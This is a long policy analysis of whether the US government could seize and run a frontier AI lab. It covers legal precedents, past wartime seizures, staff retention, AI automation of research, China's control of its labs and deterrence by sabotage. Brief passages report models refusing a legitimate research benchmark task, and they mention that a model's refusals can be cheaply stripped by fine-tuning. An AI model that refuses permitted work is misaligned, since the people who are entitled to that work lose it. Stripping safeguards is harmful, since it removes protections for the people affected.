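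The draft's disclosure requirement would matter more in practice. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and couldn't deploy a model if they refused, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The foundation argues that this would create a new target for thieves. It cites 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, and a breach in July 2025 at a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. It adds that the draft gives the department 90 days to build the testing programme and no extra money.

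Requiring labs to hand over their weights in exchange for a deployment licence might let the government obtain the weights without paying for them. In the Monsanto case, the company had submitted secret data about its pesticides in order to sell them. The Supreme Court found no taking where Monsanto had known in advance how the government could use the data. A lab seeking a licence might be in the same position. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisin growers, the court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. Labs would argue that their models are ordinary products like raisins, while the government would compare them to pesticides.

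Congress could go much further and pass a law that explicitly authorizes seizure, with conditions for using it and a formula for compensation. That would put the president in Jackson's strongest category. If the law named a single company, the company could argue that Congress was punishing it without trial, which the Constitution forbids. But the Russian software firm Kaspersky lost a similar argument in 2018. A law covering every frontier lab would be easier to defend in court, but it would unsettle the whole industry.

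### What earlier takeovers looked like

The United States has often taken control of private businesses, mostly during wars.

| Case | Cause | Who ran it | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Wartime congestion | A federal agency, with the existing managers | Rent based on earlier income | Returned after federal losses of about $1.1 billion |
| Coal mines, 1943 | Miners' strikes | Interior Department, through mine managers | Courts decided claims later | Returned |
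| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Company defied a labour ruling | Commerce Department, then the Army | Left to later claims | Returned before the Supreme Court ruled |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Race to build an atomic bomb | Companies and universities under contract | Costs, usually plus a fee | Two kinds of bomb by 1945 |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Planned strike | The companies' presidents | None before the ruling | Returned on the Supreme Court's order |

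The railways are the best example of a takeover with solid legal support. A 1916 law let the president take over transport in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it in December 1917, when freight cars were jamming the eastern ports. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the network. In March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners hadn't consented, but most had little reason to fight, because their income was guaranteed while wages and other costs were rising. The government returned the lines in March 1920.

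Sewell Avery, chairman of the retail and mail-order company Montgomery Ward, refused to follow a War Labor Board order about the company's union. In April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office during a government seizure that lasted two weeks. The dispute continued, and in December the Army took over Ward's premises in seven cities. The government relied on a law about plants that produced goods. Within a month, a district judge ruled that the law didn't cover a retailer, but the Army stayed while the government appealed. In June 1945 an appeals court read "production" broadly and ruled for the government, which returned the stores in October. An AI lab would face a similar dispute over whether old laws about plants and materials cover a model.

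The government didn't seize the companies that worked on the Manhattan Project, which supporters of a government AI project often cite. General Leslie Groves persuaded DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont's executives were reluctant, partly because critics had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War. They accepted a fee of one dollar above costs, gave up any patents, and insisted that the government protect the company against liability and let it leave after the war. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. There was no existing bomb industry to take over, and the government owned the new plants from the start. It did condemn land for the sites, and the farming families who owned that land had no choice.

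Of the five cases, only Montgomery Ward and the steel mills were clearly hostile, meaning that the owners resisted. The railway takeover was compulsory but not very hostile. In the coal seizures, the government was mainly trying to get miners back to work, and many owners cooperated. The same is true of most of the several dozen seizures that Roosevelt and Truman ordered during and just after the Second World War.

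None of the hostile cases closely resembles seizing a frontier lab. The government wanted those businesses to keep making or selling the same things, and the same workers could do that under government control. A government that seized a lab over its refusals would want a different product, and would need people to keep inventing new ones. The precedents show that seizures can last for months, especially when a statute authorizes them, but they're weak evidence that seizing a lab would work.

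### How likely a seizure is to stand

Under the laws in force in early December 2026, there is probably a 10% to 30% chance that courts would let the government keep a whole frontier lab. There is perhaps an even chance that they would uphold an order to supply a model without contractual limits, and a somewhat lower chance that they would uphold forced retraining. These are rough judgments, since no court has decided a similar case.

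They are low enough to change the earlier results. The smooth seizure, in which 90% of the lab's capability survives and disruption lasts two months, was credible when p was 0.6. With the other invented values unchanged, it stops being credible if p falls below 0.4. Doubling the stakes of rivalry with China lowers that threshold only to about 0.34. A government that expected to lose in court would therefore have little reason to carry out even a smooth seizure.

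A statute that clearly authorized seizure could reverse this. If it raised p to 0.9, the damaging seizure would be worth 17 to the government, compared with 20 for leaving the lab alone. Doubling the stakes would change those values to 44 and 40, so rivalry would make the threat credible instead of weakening it, as it did at the original p. Labs should probably watch a seizure bill that might pass more closely than speeches about the Defense Production Act.

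A judge could temporarily block a takeover within days, and a ruling on its legality might take a few weeks. The steel case got a final ruling in under two months, but Montgomery Ward never got one, and the Army kept control of the company for almost ten months. Compensation takes much longer. The Pewee Coal Company won its claim in 1951 over the 1943 seizure, and a shareholder's suit over the government's 2008 stake in the insurer AIG lasted from 2011 to 2018.

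Even a fast ruling could come too late to protect a model's weights. Truman could return a steel mill more or less as he had found it, but officials could copy the weights in hours. A judge who later ordered them to delete every copy could not easily check that they had.

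## What a seized lab would keep and what it would lose

Officials who copied a model's weights would get the model as it stood that day. Most of a frontier lab's value lies in the better model it will have a few months later, which depends on people, money and customers as well as files. The share of a lab's capability that would survive a takeover, k in the formula for a credible threat, therefore combines assets that would survive to very different degrees. The timings in the table are rough judgments.

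| Asset | How fast the government could take it | Whether it would still work | How fast it would lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours | Yes, on suitable computers | Mostly within a year |
| Code and data | Days | Yes, but outsiders would struggle with the code | Within a year or two |
| Computers | Weeks for existing ones | Yes, with a good team | Over several years |
| Tacit knowledge | It couldn't | Only if people stay and cooperate | Within months, without new research |
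| Staff | It couldn't | Depends on pay, trust and the work | From the first resignations |
| Investors | Cash at once, future funding never | Only if they expect a return | Within days, once the shares trade publicly |
| Customers | Contracts at once, loyalty never | Only while the product is competitive | As contracts come up for renewal |

### Files and machines

The seized weights would soon be out of date. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects a model obtained under pressure to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter, and thinks that within a year it might be worse than what a capable hobbyist can run at home. The second estimate fits the measured gap between American and Chinese models. If that gap is three to nine months, the Chinese armed forces could download a model about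 as good as the seized one within a year.

While the weights were still valuable, the government could probably remove a model's refusals without the lab's help. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A modern model that works alone for hours may be harder to alter this way without making it worse at its job, but a few competent engineers could probably do it crudely.

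Training code is less useful to people who didn't write it. Hallard points out that any lab knows how to use a new chip, but may struggle to use an improvement that another lab designed around its own architecture. Old training data would keep much of its value, but the record of how people use the model, which helps a lab train the next one, would stop growing if customers left.

A seized lab's computers would still work under a new owner. A lab that received them could put them to new use within weeks, whereas orders for new chips take months or years. But computing power alone doesn't make a frontier lab. Elon Musk's xAI has a lot of it and now rents some to Anthropic. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht takes this as a sign that even companies close to the frontier see no business case for being second best.

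Most of the know-how for using all this is unwritten. Hallard describes researchers choosing the settings for a training run partly by guesswork, trusting small experiments to predict the results of big ones, and investigating why a run disappointed. A government could seize the records of every experiment and still not know which results a good researcher would have distrusted.

### Hallard's scenario

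Hallard extends the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon into a fictional story about what coercion would do to a lab. The story is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and it assumes that a determined government will eventually get its way legally.

The government first forces the lab to provide an existing model on the government's terms. When that model becomes outdated, officials demand the newest one. They get it without the contractual limits, but the model refuses to help with automated targeting or to sort what appear to be intercepted American emails. Officials then demand a version that is equally intelligent but never refuses. The lab replies that no such product exists and that nobody knows how to specify it. After a legal fight, the lab has to make one anyway, and the government is now directing the lab's work as well as using it.

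The staff deliver the altered model but take twice as long as usual. They work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves. Over the next month, three or four essential people leave, probably senior alignment researchers who are rich enough to give up their shares. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which slows work unrelated to the government.

Investors then start to worry about political risk. Hallard puts the labs' valuations at about 25 times revenue and their computing commitments at up to tens of billions of dollars each. A lab in that position needs to keep raising money, and the threat of government involvement makes this harder even before a seizure. If the lab failed, it would damage the large technology companies that invested in it and built data centres for it. So the government guarantees the lab's debts, and in return takes board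 seats and demands more reporting and classified work.

The government now has control, but security clearances divide the workforce and decisions take longer. Employees who came for the money leave because the share price has fallen. Customers leave when they notice that the product has fallen behind, and the lab loses their revenue and usage data. In Hallard's ending, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier, and American competitors, foreign labs or open-weight models have taken its place.

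Hallard thinks the decline would be fast because several feedback loops that help a leading lab can also work in reverse. Good models attract customers, whose data and payments help build better models. A good coding model also helps the lab's developers build the next one.

### How the scenario fits the events of 2026

The first step is realistic, since a copied model does lose its edge within months. The second is less certain, because a government with the weights might not need the lab's engineers until it wanted the next model.

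There is little evidence yet on whether resentful staff would work more slowly. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, so the supply-chain designation in February and the export restrictions in June didn't visibly slow the company down. But Hallard expects the trouble to start when the government makes engineers build something, which it never did at Anthropic.

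The fall in valuation hasn't happened. Anthropic was worth $61 billion in mid-2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, and was aiming for $1.4 trillion before its share sale in November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the sale could be the biggest in history. Investors may have thought that the threat of a takeover was empty, or that growth outweighed it. They could still change their minds, and because the shares now trade publicly, the share price would fall the same day.

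Customers stayed too. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year part-way through 2026. That growth is reassuring for the company because many of its customers could easily leave. In mid-2025, most of its revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products, and such companies can often switch to a competitor's model with modest software changes.

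Hallard's bailout depends on a large fall in revenue or funding. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash would cover only about 15% of its long-term commitments, so it couldn't survive such a fall for long. But while computing is scarce, the suppliers could rent the machines to somebody else, and the government might prefer that to a rescue. A bailout could also come without coercion, as in Schneier's proposal to nationalise labs that investors have given up on. Owners facing bankruptcy might welcome the offer. So an ordinary market crash could give the government control more cheaply than a confrontation would, and give staff less reason to resent it.

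So far, the events of 2026 are evidence against Hallard's claim that threats alone can start the decline. They provide little evidence about what would happen if officials were inside the company telling researchers what to build.

### Whether the staff would leave

OpenAI's employees provided the best-known example of staff power. On 17 November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it couldn't have kept the company together afterwards. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

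But the employees were in an unusually strong position. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there with the same colleagues. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Nobody knows how many would have moved. After a government seizure, Microsoft might hesitate to hire a whole lab if the government, one of its largest customers, objected.

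Meta's recruitment shows that a rich employer can hire famous researchers and still not have a leading lab. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Hallard reports that Meta hired top researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but hadn't regained a place alongside the best American labs by early 2026. A government trying to rebuild a depleted lab would probably offer less money and impose more rules. But OpenAI and DeepMind stayed at the frontier after losing those researchers, so three or four resignations in a month may hurt a lab much less than Hallard suggests.

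Protests against military work have produced far more signatures than resignations. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing the limits Anthropic had set. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned the next month over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI kept the agreement.

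A single resignation can still do political damage. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, his departure added to public anxiety about AI, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Coxon was protesting the dangers of AI, not the Pentagon, but similar statements from a seized lab could turn voters and Congress against the takeover even if most of the researchers stayed.

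A national emergency would probably keep more researchers at a seized lab. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme. Hardly any of the other scientists left, even when Germany surrendered the following May. But those scientists had joined to build a weapon, while many AI researchers joined companies that promised caution. Some AI researchers might drop their objections after a Chinese attack on American hospitals or power stations. They would be much harder to persuade if officials declared an emergency during a dispute over contract terms.

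The government might also drive out people who wanted to stay. A meaningful share of frontier lab employees are on visas or have a second nationality, according to Hallard, and classified work would require many of them to get security clearances. Officials could offer faster visas to those who cooperated, which would give them some leverage over staff they couldn't legally compel. But a clearance system strict enough to keep out Chinese spies would also exclude some loyal researchers.

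California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher at a seized lab who dislikes government managers or has lost a fortune in shares could soon move to a competitor. Moving wouldn't help someone who objects to autonomous weapons if the competitor had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hallard expects a determined government to pressure the whole industry by steering chips, loans, visas and permits towards cooperative labs. Researchers with moral objections would then have to look to universities, start-ups or other countries.

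Where departing researchers go matters more to the country than to the seized lab. The lab loses valuable knowledge whenever a researcher leaves, but the United States keeps that knowledge if the researcher joins another American company. If the researcher moves abroad or gives up the work, the knowledge no longer contributes to the American lead.

### How much of the research AI already does

All this assumes that a lab needs its researchers. The main counterargument is that AI is taking over their work, and that a seized lab would keep the AI along with the weights.

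Claude produced over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing the following month. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. A July analysis by a staff member at METR (2026) explains why the figure is hard to interpret. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little without more human thought, or it may have sped up coding by less, with the extra code worth more. In the first case, the people who supply the thought are the bottleneck, and losing them would hurt the lab a great deal.

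In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also published an index of how much of the company's research as a whole is done by AI. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either worked with people or led in more than 90% of the research, but it did none of the research entirely alone. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that the index relies partly on AI to judge work that AI did, and that the industry has no standard method.

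METR's November assessment is the best outside check. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. The doubled pace they found applies only to well-specified tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

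Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than replacing them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

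OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher, when asked, would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. People may answer such questions carelessly, but losing two-fifths of its staff might hurt a seized lab less than losing its agents. The agents' performance is uneven, however. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35% of attempts to launch one. They finished nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

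### Whether AI has research judgment

Hallard's argument depends more on judgment about which experiments to run than on coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure that judgment separately. A "Researcher" designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The eight tasks include choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts.

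Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of them from leading AI companies, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each task. They scored the models by how much computing they needed, so a model that took 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20 scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

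The results are less dramatic when computing is left out, because the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. But someone running a lab has to decide which problem deserves six months and a large part of the computing budget, often without a clear score at the end.

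Models look weaker on judgments of that kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. In another Anthropic experiment, which used difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The trend is upward, but these results don't suggest that a government could do without the senior researchers.

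Google DeepMind's account from October is more cautious than Anthropic's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). People remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training failures. DeepMind's index of model capability rose about 30% faster after April than before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident in late November, when he said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

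The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Judging by the published figures, either company would still be crippled if it lost its senior researchers, but Anthropic could probably give agents more of its junior and routine work than the other company could.

### Nationalization by patience

Hallard sees four ways the struggle could end. The government might back one favoured lab, which would grow lazy without competition. Several labs might distort their research by competing to please officials. Talent and money might leave for other countries or open-weight projects. Or the government might wait until the labs needed few researchers and then take control without damaging them. Hallard calls this last outcome "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely in the long run.

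As AI takes over the research, power inside a lab moves from hundreds of researchers to a small group of executives. Hallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people with one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. The government has long experience handling executives. It can replace them, put its own people on the board, or threaten them with personal liability. Those methods work badly on a large research staff, whose members can resign one by one.

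Automation would also make a lab more like the mines and oil wells that governments have often seized. Some of the know-how that used to exist only in researchers' heads would end up in the weights and in the agents' records of what they tried and why. In the invented example from earlier, the threat of a seizure was credible if the government would keep 90% of the lab's capability, but not if it would keep only half. Automation could raise the share kept from half to 90%, which would make the threat credible if the courts let the seizure stand.

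The last few researchers might become more powerful before they became unnecessary. If AI agents do everything except choose the research direction, the value of their work depends on the people who can choose it well. Hallard admits that the last 50 people at the lab might keep enormous leverage indefinitely. The government could also win them over more easily than a staff of thousands, and a competitor could hire them more easily.

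A government that took over a lab's automated researchers would also inherit their refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks, although it was a legitimate research problem. Officials could try to train the refusals out of a model, but they'd need someone they trusted to check that the training hadn't made it worse at research.

Waiting is also hard for politicians. The uses that a lab refuses today may be the ones the Pentagon wants most, and a president near the end of a term gains little if a successor carries out a smooth takeover of the lab. But the wait could be short. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that fully self-improving AI would begin within three to twelve months, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*. If they are roughly right, an official could get much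 of the benefit of waiting within one presidential term.

A lab has a reason to settle with the government early, while officials still need the lab's staff. Automating more slowly would preserve the staff's bargaining power, but competition makes this almost impossible because other labs would pull ahead. An early agreement would still have to hold after that bargaining power was gone. Once officials believed they could run the lab without its researchers, they would have less to lose by breaking their promises.

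## How China controls its labs and how it might respond

Beijing would react to an American takeover, and its reaction would be one of the takeover's drawbacks. The calculations so far leave this out, because they assume that China moves at a steady pace whatever Washington does. How Beijing reacted would depend partly on how much control it already has over its own labs, most of which belong to private companies.

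### Steering without ownership

The Chinese government directs AI companies mainly by controlling things they need, such as permission to offer a model to the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before releasing it to the Chinese public. Part of this process covers how the model answers politically sensitive questions. The American review set up in June 2026, by contrast, is voluntary and mostly about cyberattacks.

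The Communist Party also operates inside firms through party branches, which its constitution calls for in any workplace with at least three party members. A branch in a private company doesn't normally vote on business decisions, but it gives officials direct access to management. Sometimes the state also buys a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

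Computing power may be the Chinese government's strongest means of controlling labs, because they are so short of it. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising state-owned enterprises has pushed them to build more computing capacity, and that the latest five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease it. Officials can then favour labs that cooperate, and state-owned companies can become those labs' customers. American limits on chips and rented computers probably strengthen this control, since a lab that can't rent computers abroad has to find them in China.

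Leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but the new restrictions depend on a person's importance to the country as well as rank and employer. By late September, officials had told several specialists that their relatives needed permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

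These curbs matter because the hardest part of any seizure is keeping the staff. Beijing could stop an unhappy researcher from taking a job abroad, which Washington couldn't easily do, so China would probably keep more of a seized lab's know-how in the country. But Beijing couldn't make that researcher do good work, and the curbs may persuade ambitious engineers to emigrate earlier in their careers.

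In the clearest case of control over a foreign deal, Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, without taking ownership of the company. Manus began in China and moved its registration to Singapore, but its developers were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase in April 2026, apparently after it had closed. Authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that by August the acquisition was off and Manus was resuming independent operations. Beijing also requires government approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

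### More power to seize, less need to

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has far more power over private companies than Washington does and therefore less need to seize them, so Americans are half right to think it could nationalise its labs overnight. In the takeover formula, N is high for Beijing because it already gets most of what it wants while the labs stay private.

The essay adds that a blunt takeover would damage the labs because they depend on young engineers, competition between cities, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalised lab that lost its best people, or spent its time reporting to officials, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. As evidence, the essay cites the repeated emphasis in Chinese policy documents on pay reform, attracting talent and letting people move between companies and institutes.

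That evidence is indirect, since Beijing hasn't seized a frontier lab. Its earlier campaign against technology companies is a better guide. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant from going public in November 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the following spring. The campaign frightened investors, and Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The government later spent years reassuring private business, including with a 2025 law promoting the private economy. Chinese leaders therefore have recent experience of how expensive heavy-handed intervention can be.

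The Cairo Review essay lists circumstances that could still push Beijing towards harder measures, such as an indispensable lab resisting guidance on military work, or a crisis over Taiwan. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose priorities differed from the state's. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory access and direct instructions.

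### Are Chinese labs already state labs?

DeepSeek's ownership doesn't support the view, common among American analysts, that Chinese labs are effectively nationalised. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company before it first raised outside money in 2026, and put in about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion himself. The government's AI fund had at one point planned to lead the round but invested only about $150 million, which would buy about 0.3% of the company at a $50 billion valuation.

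The state fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. It invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the others had to invest without votes through a partnership that Liang manages, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. In October, some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state's financial role is clearly growing, but Liang was able to limit the government's fund to a minor stake, so DeepSeek isn't run like a government department.

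The state and the labs do not always act together. In September the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. Anthropic's policy paper reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate drones. These findings are compatible because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and use them without the company's help. Chinese military contracts are also much harder for outsiders to see than American ones, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

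The American claim is strongest on whether a lab can refuse the state. A 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese lab that publicly told the army which uses of its AI it would allow, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, could expect little help from the courts. The state doesn't own these labs or choose most of their research, but it could probably make them comply on anything it cared about enough.

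China came within months of the frontier with private labs competing against each other, so the argument that America must nationalise its labs because China already has is a poor one. Unlike Washington, Beijing is confident that no lab will refuse it, and it gained that confidence without owning the labs.

### What Beijing would see in a takeover

Chinese analysts already regard American labs as close to the state. According to The Cairo Review, they took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles override national security. They have also noticed that a former head of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board and that American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons.

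A takeover would therefore mostly confirm what Chinese analysts already suspect, which is a reason to expect a smaller shock than Americans might fear. But an open act of government would give Chinese officials who wanted a crash programme a much stronger case than those suspicions do for money, electricity and authority over private labs. Beijing might also take it as evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold, since it might see no other reason for Washington to do something so disruptive.

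A takeover could also help Chinese companies abroad. The Cairo Review essay suggests that the June restrictions on Fable 5 made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to foreign customers, because the US government cannot switch them off. A model owned by that government would presumably worry these customers more.

### One American project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most careful account of how a merged American effort would change the race. It is about merging all Western projects, not seizing one lab, and Forethought, a research group, presents it as a rough note.

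The case for merging American labs is that they divide the country's computing power between them. Pooling it would speed up the best project and could lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead might make the race safer, because the United States could slow down later, when the systems became dangerous, without falling behind.

Each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, according to the earlier estimate. Merging four equal labs would give the combined project four times the computing power of each, or two doublings, so the benefit would be roughly six and a half months. The project wouldn't gain this immediately, and six months of confusion during the merger would cancel nearly all of it.

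Forethought lists several other factors that could offset the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might merge its own labs in reply, and might do so faster. If it also combined four equal labs, it would gain the same six and a half months by the same arithmetic, and the US lead would be no longer than before. Beijing might also try to slow the Americans down directly, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop and check the results, even with a lead long enough to allow it.

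The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and better help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing the weights than to stop China.

The paper tentatively concludes that merging would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project close to one president. It stresses that this conclusion is uncertain, and says that no one should be very confident in centralisation.

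On this analysis, a hostile takeover of one lab looks worse than a merger, because it could provoke the same Chinese reaction but would pool no resources unless the government also took other companies' computers. In the earlier example, the smooth seizure was worth 38 to the government, compared with 20 for leaving the lab alone, and each month lost to China reduced the value by 3. If the takeover spurred China to gain six extra months, the seizure's advantage would be gone.

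### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a more violent reaction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate every other, so its rivals would treat a serious attempt as a threat to their survival and sabotage it before it succeeded.

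Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly severe attacks on a country's AI projects. A rival could begin by spying, then have insiders quietly spoil training runs, then use cyberattacks against data centres and power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Because countries would know this, none would expect its own bid for AI dominance to succeed, so each would hold back. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly exists. They use it to argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily spot a giant computing site in the desert and China wouldn't wait for the project to finish before responding.

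Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, agree that a country falling behind has a strong incentive to attack, because that may be its last chance. They also note that people strongly disagree about whether the country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war.

There are good reasons to doubt the theory. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for superintelligence looks much like one for a commercial assistant. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Sabotage may also achieve little, because the developer would keep its knowledge and probably a copy of the model's weights, and could resume work at another site after a few weeks or months.

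An even bigger problem with the threat to bomb American soil is that Beijing would have reason to carry it out only if it thought losing the race was worse than risking nuclear war, and it would have to decide this while unsure how close the Americans were. Threats of cyberattack are much more credible, but the attacks would do less damage. Defenders of the theory can answer that even a small chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might make a government hesitate, just as a lab may give in to a threat of seizure that it thinks is probably empty.

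Under the theory, China would have as much reason to sabotage a private company on the verge of superintelligence as a state-owned one. State ownership would matter mostly as a signal of Washington's intentions, though a merger that concentrated the work at a few sites would make it easier to attack. A takeover would most likely lead to more spying and intrusions, which a newly seized lab would struggle to resist while hundreds of unfamiliar people were using its systems.

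### How an agreement would change the case

If the United States and China agreed to limit how fast they developed AI, months of disruption at an American lab would matter less, which would make some takeovers more attractive. The middling seizure from the earlier example, in which 70% of the lab's capability survived and disruption lasted five months, was worth 17 to the government, against 20 for leaving the lab alone. If an agreement reduced the harm from each lost month from 3 to 2, the seizure would be worth 22, and a threat to carry it out would become credible. The damaging seizure wouldn't be worth more than leaving the lab alone even if delay did no harm.

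An agreement would probably also make control of a lab less valuable, because the government couldn't use the lab to race ahead. In the middling case, a 10% fall in that value would be enough to make the threat empty again.

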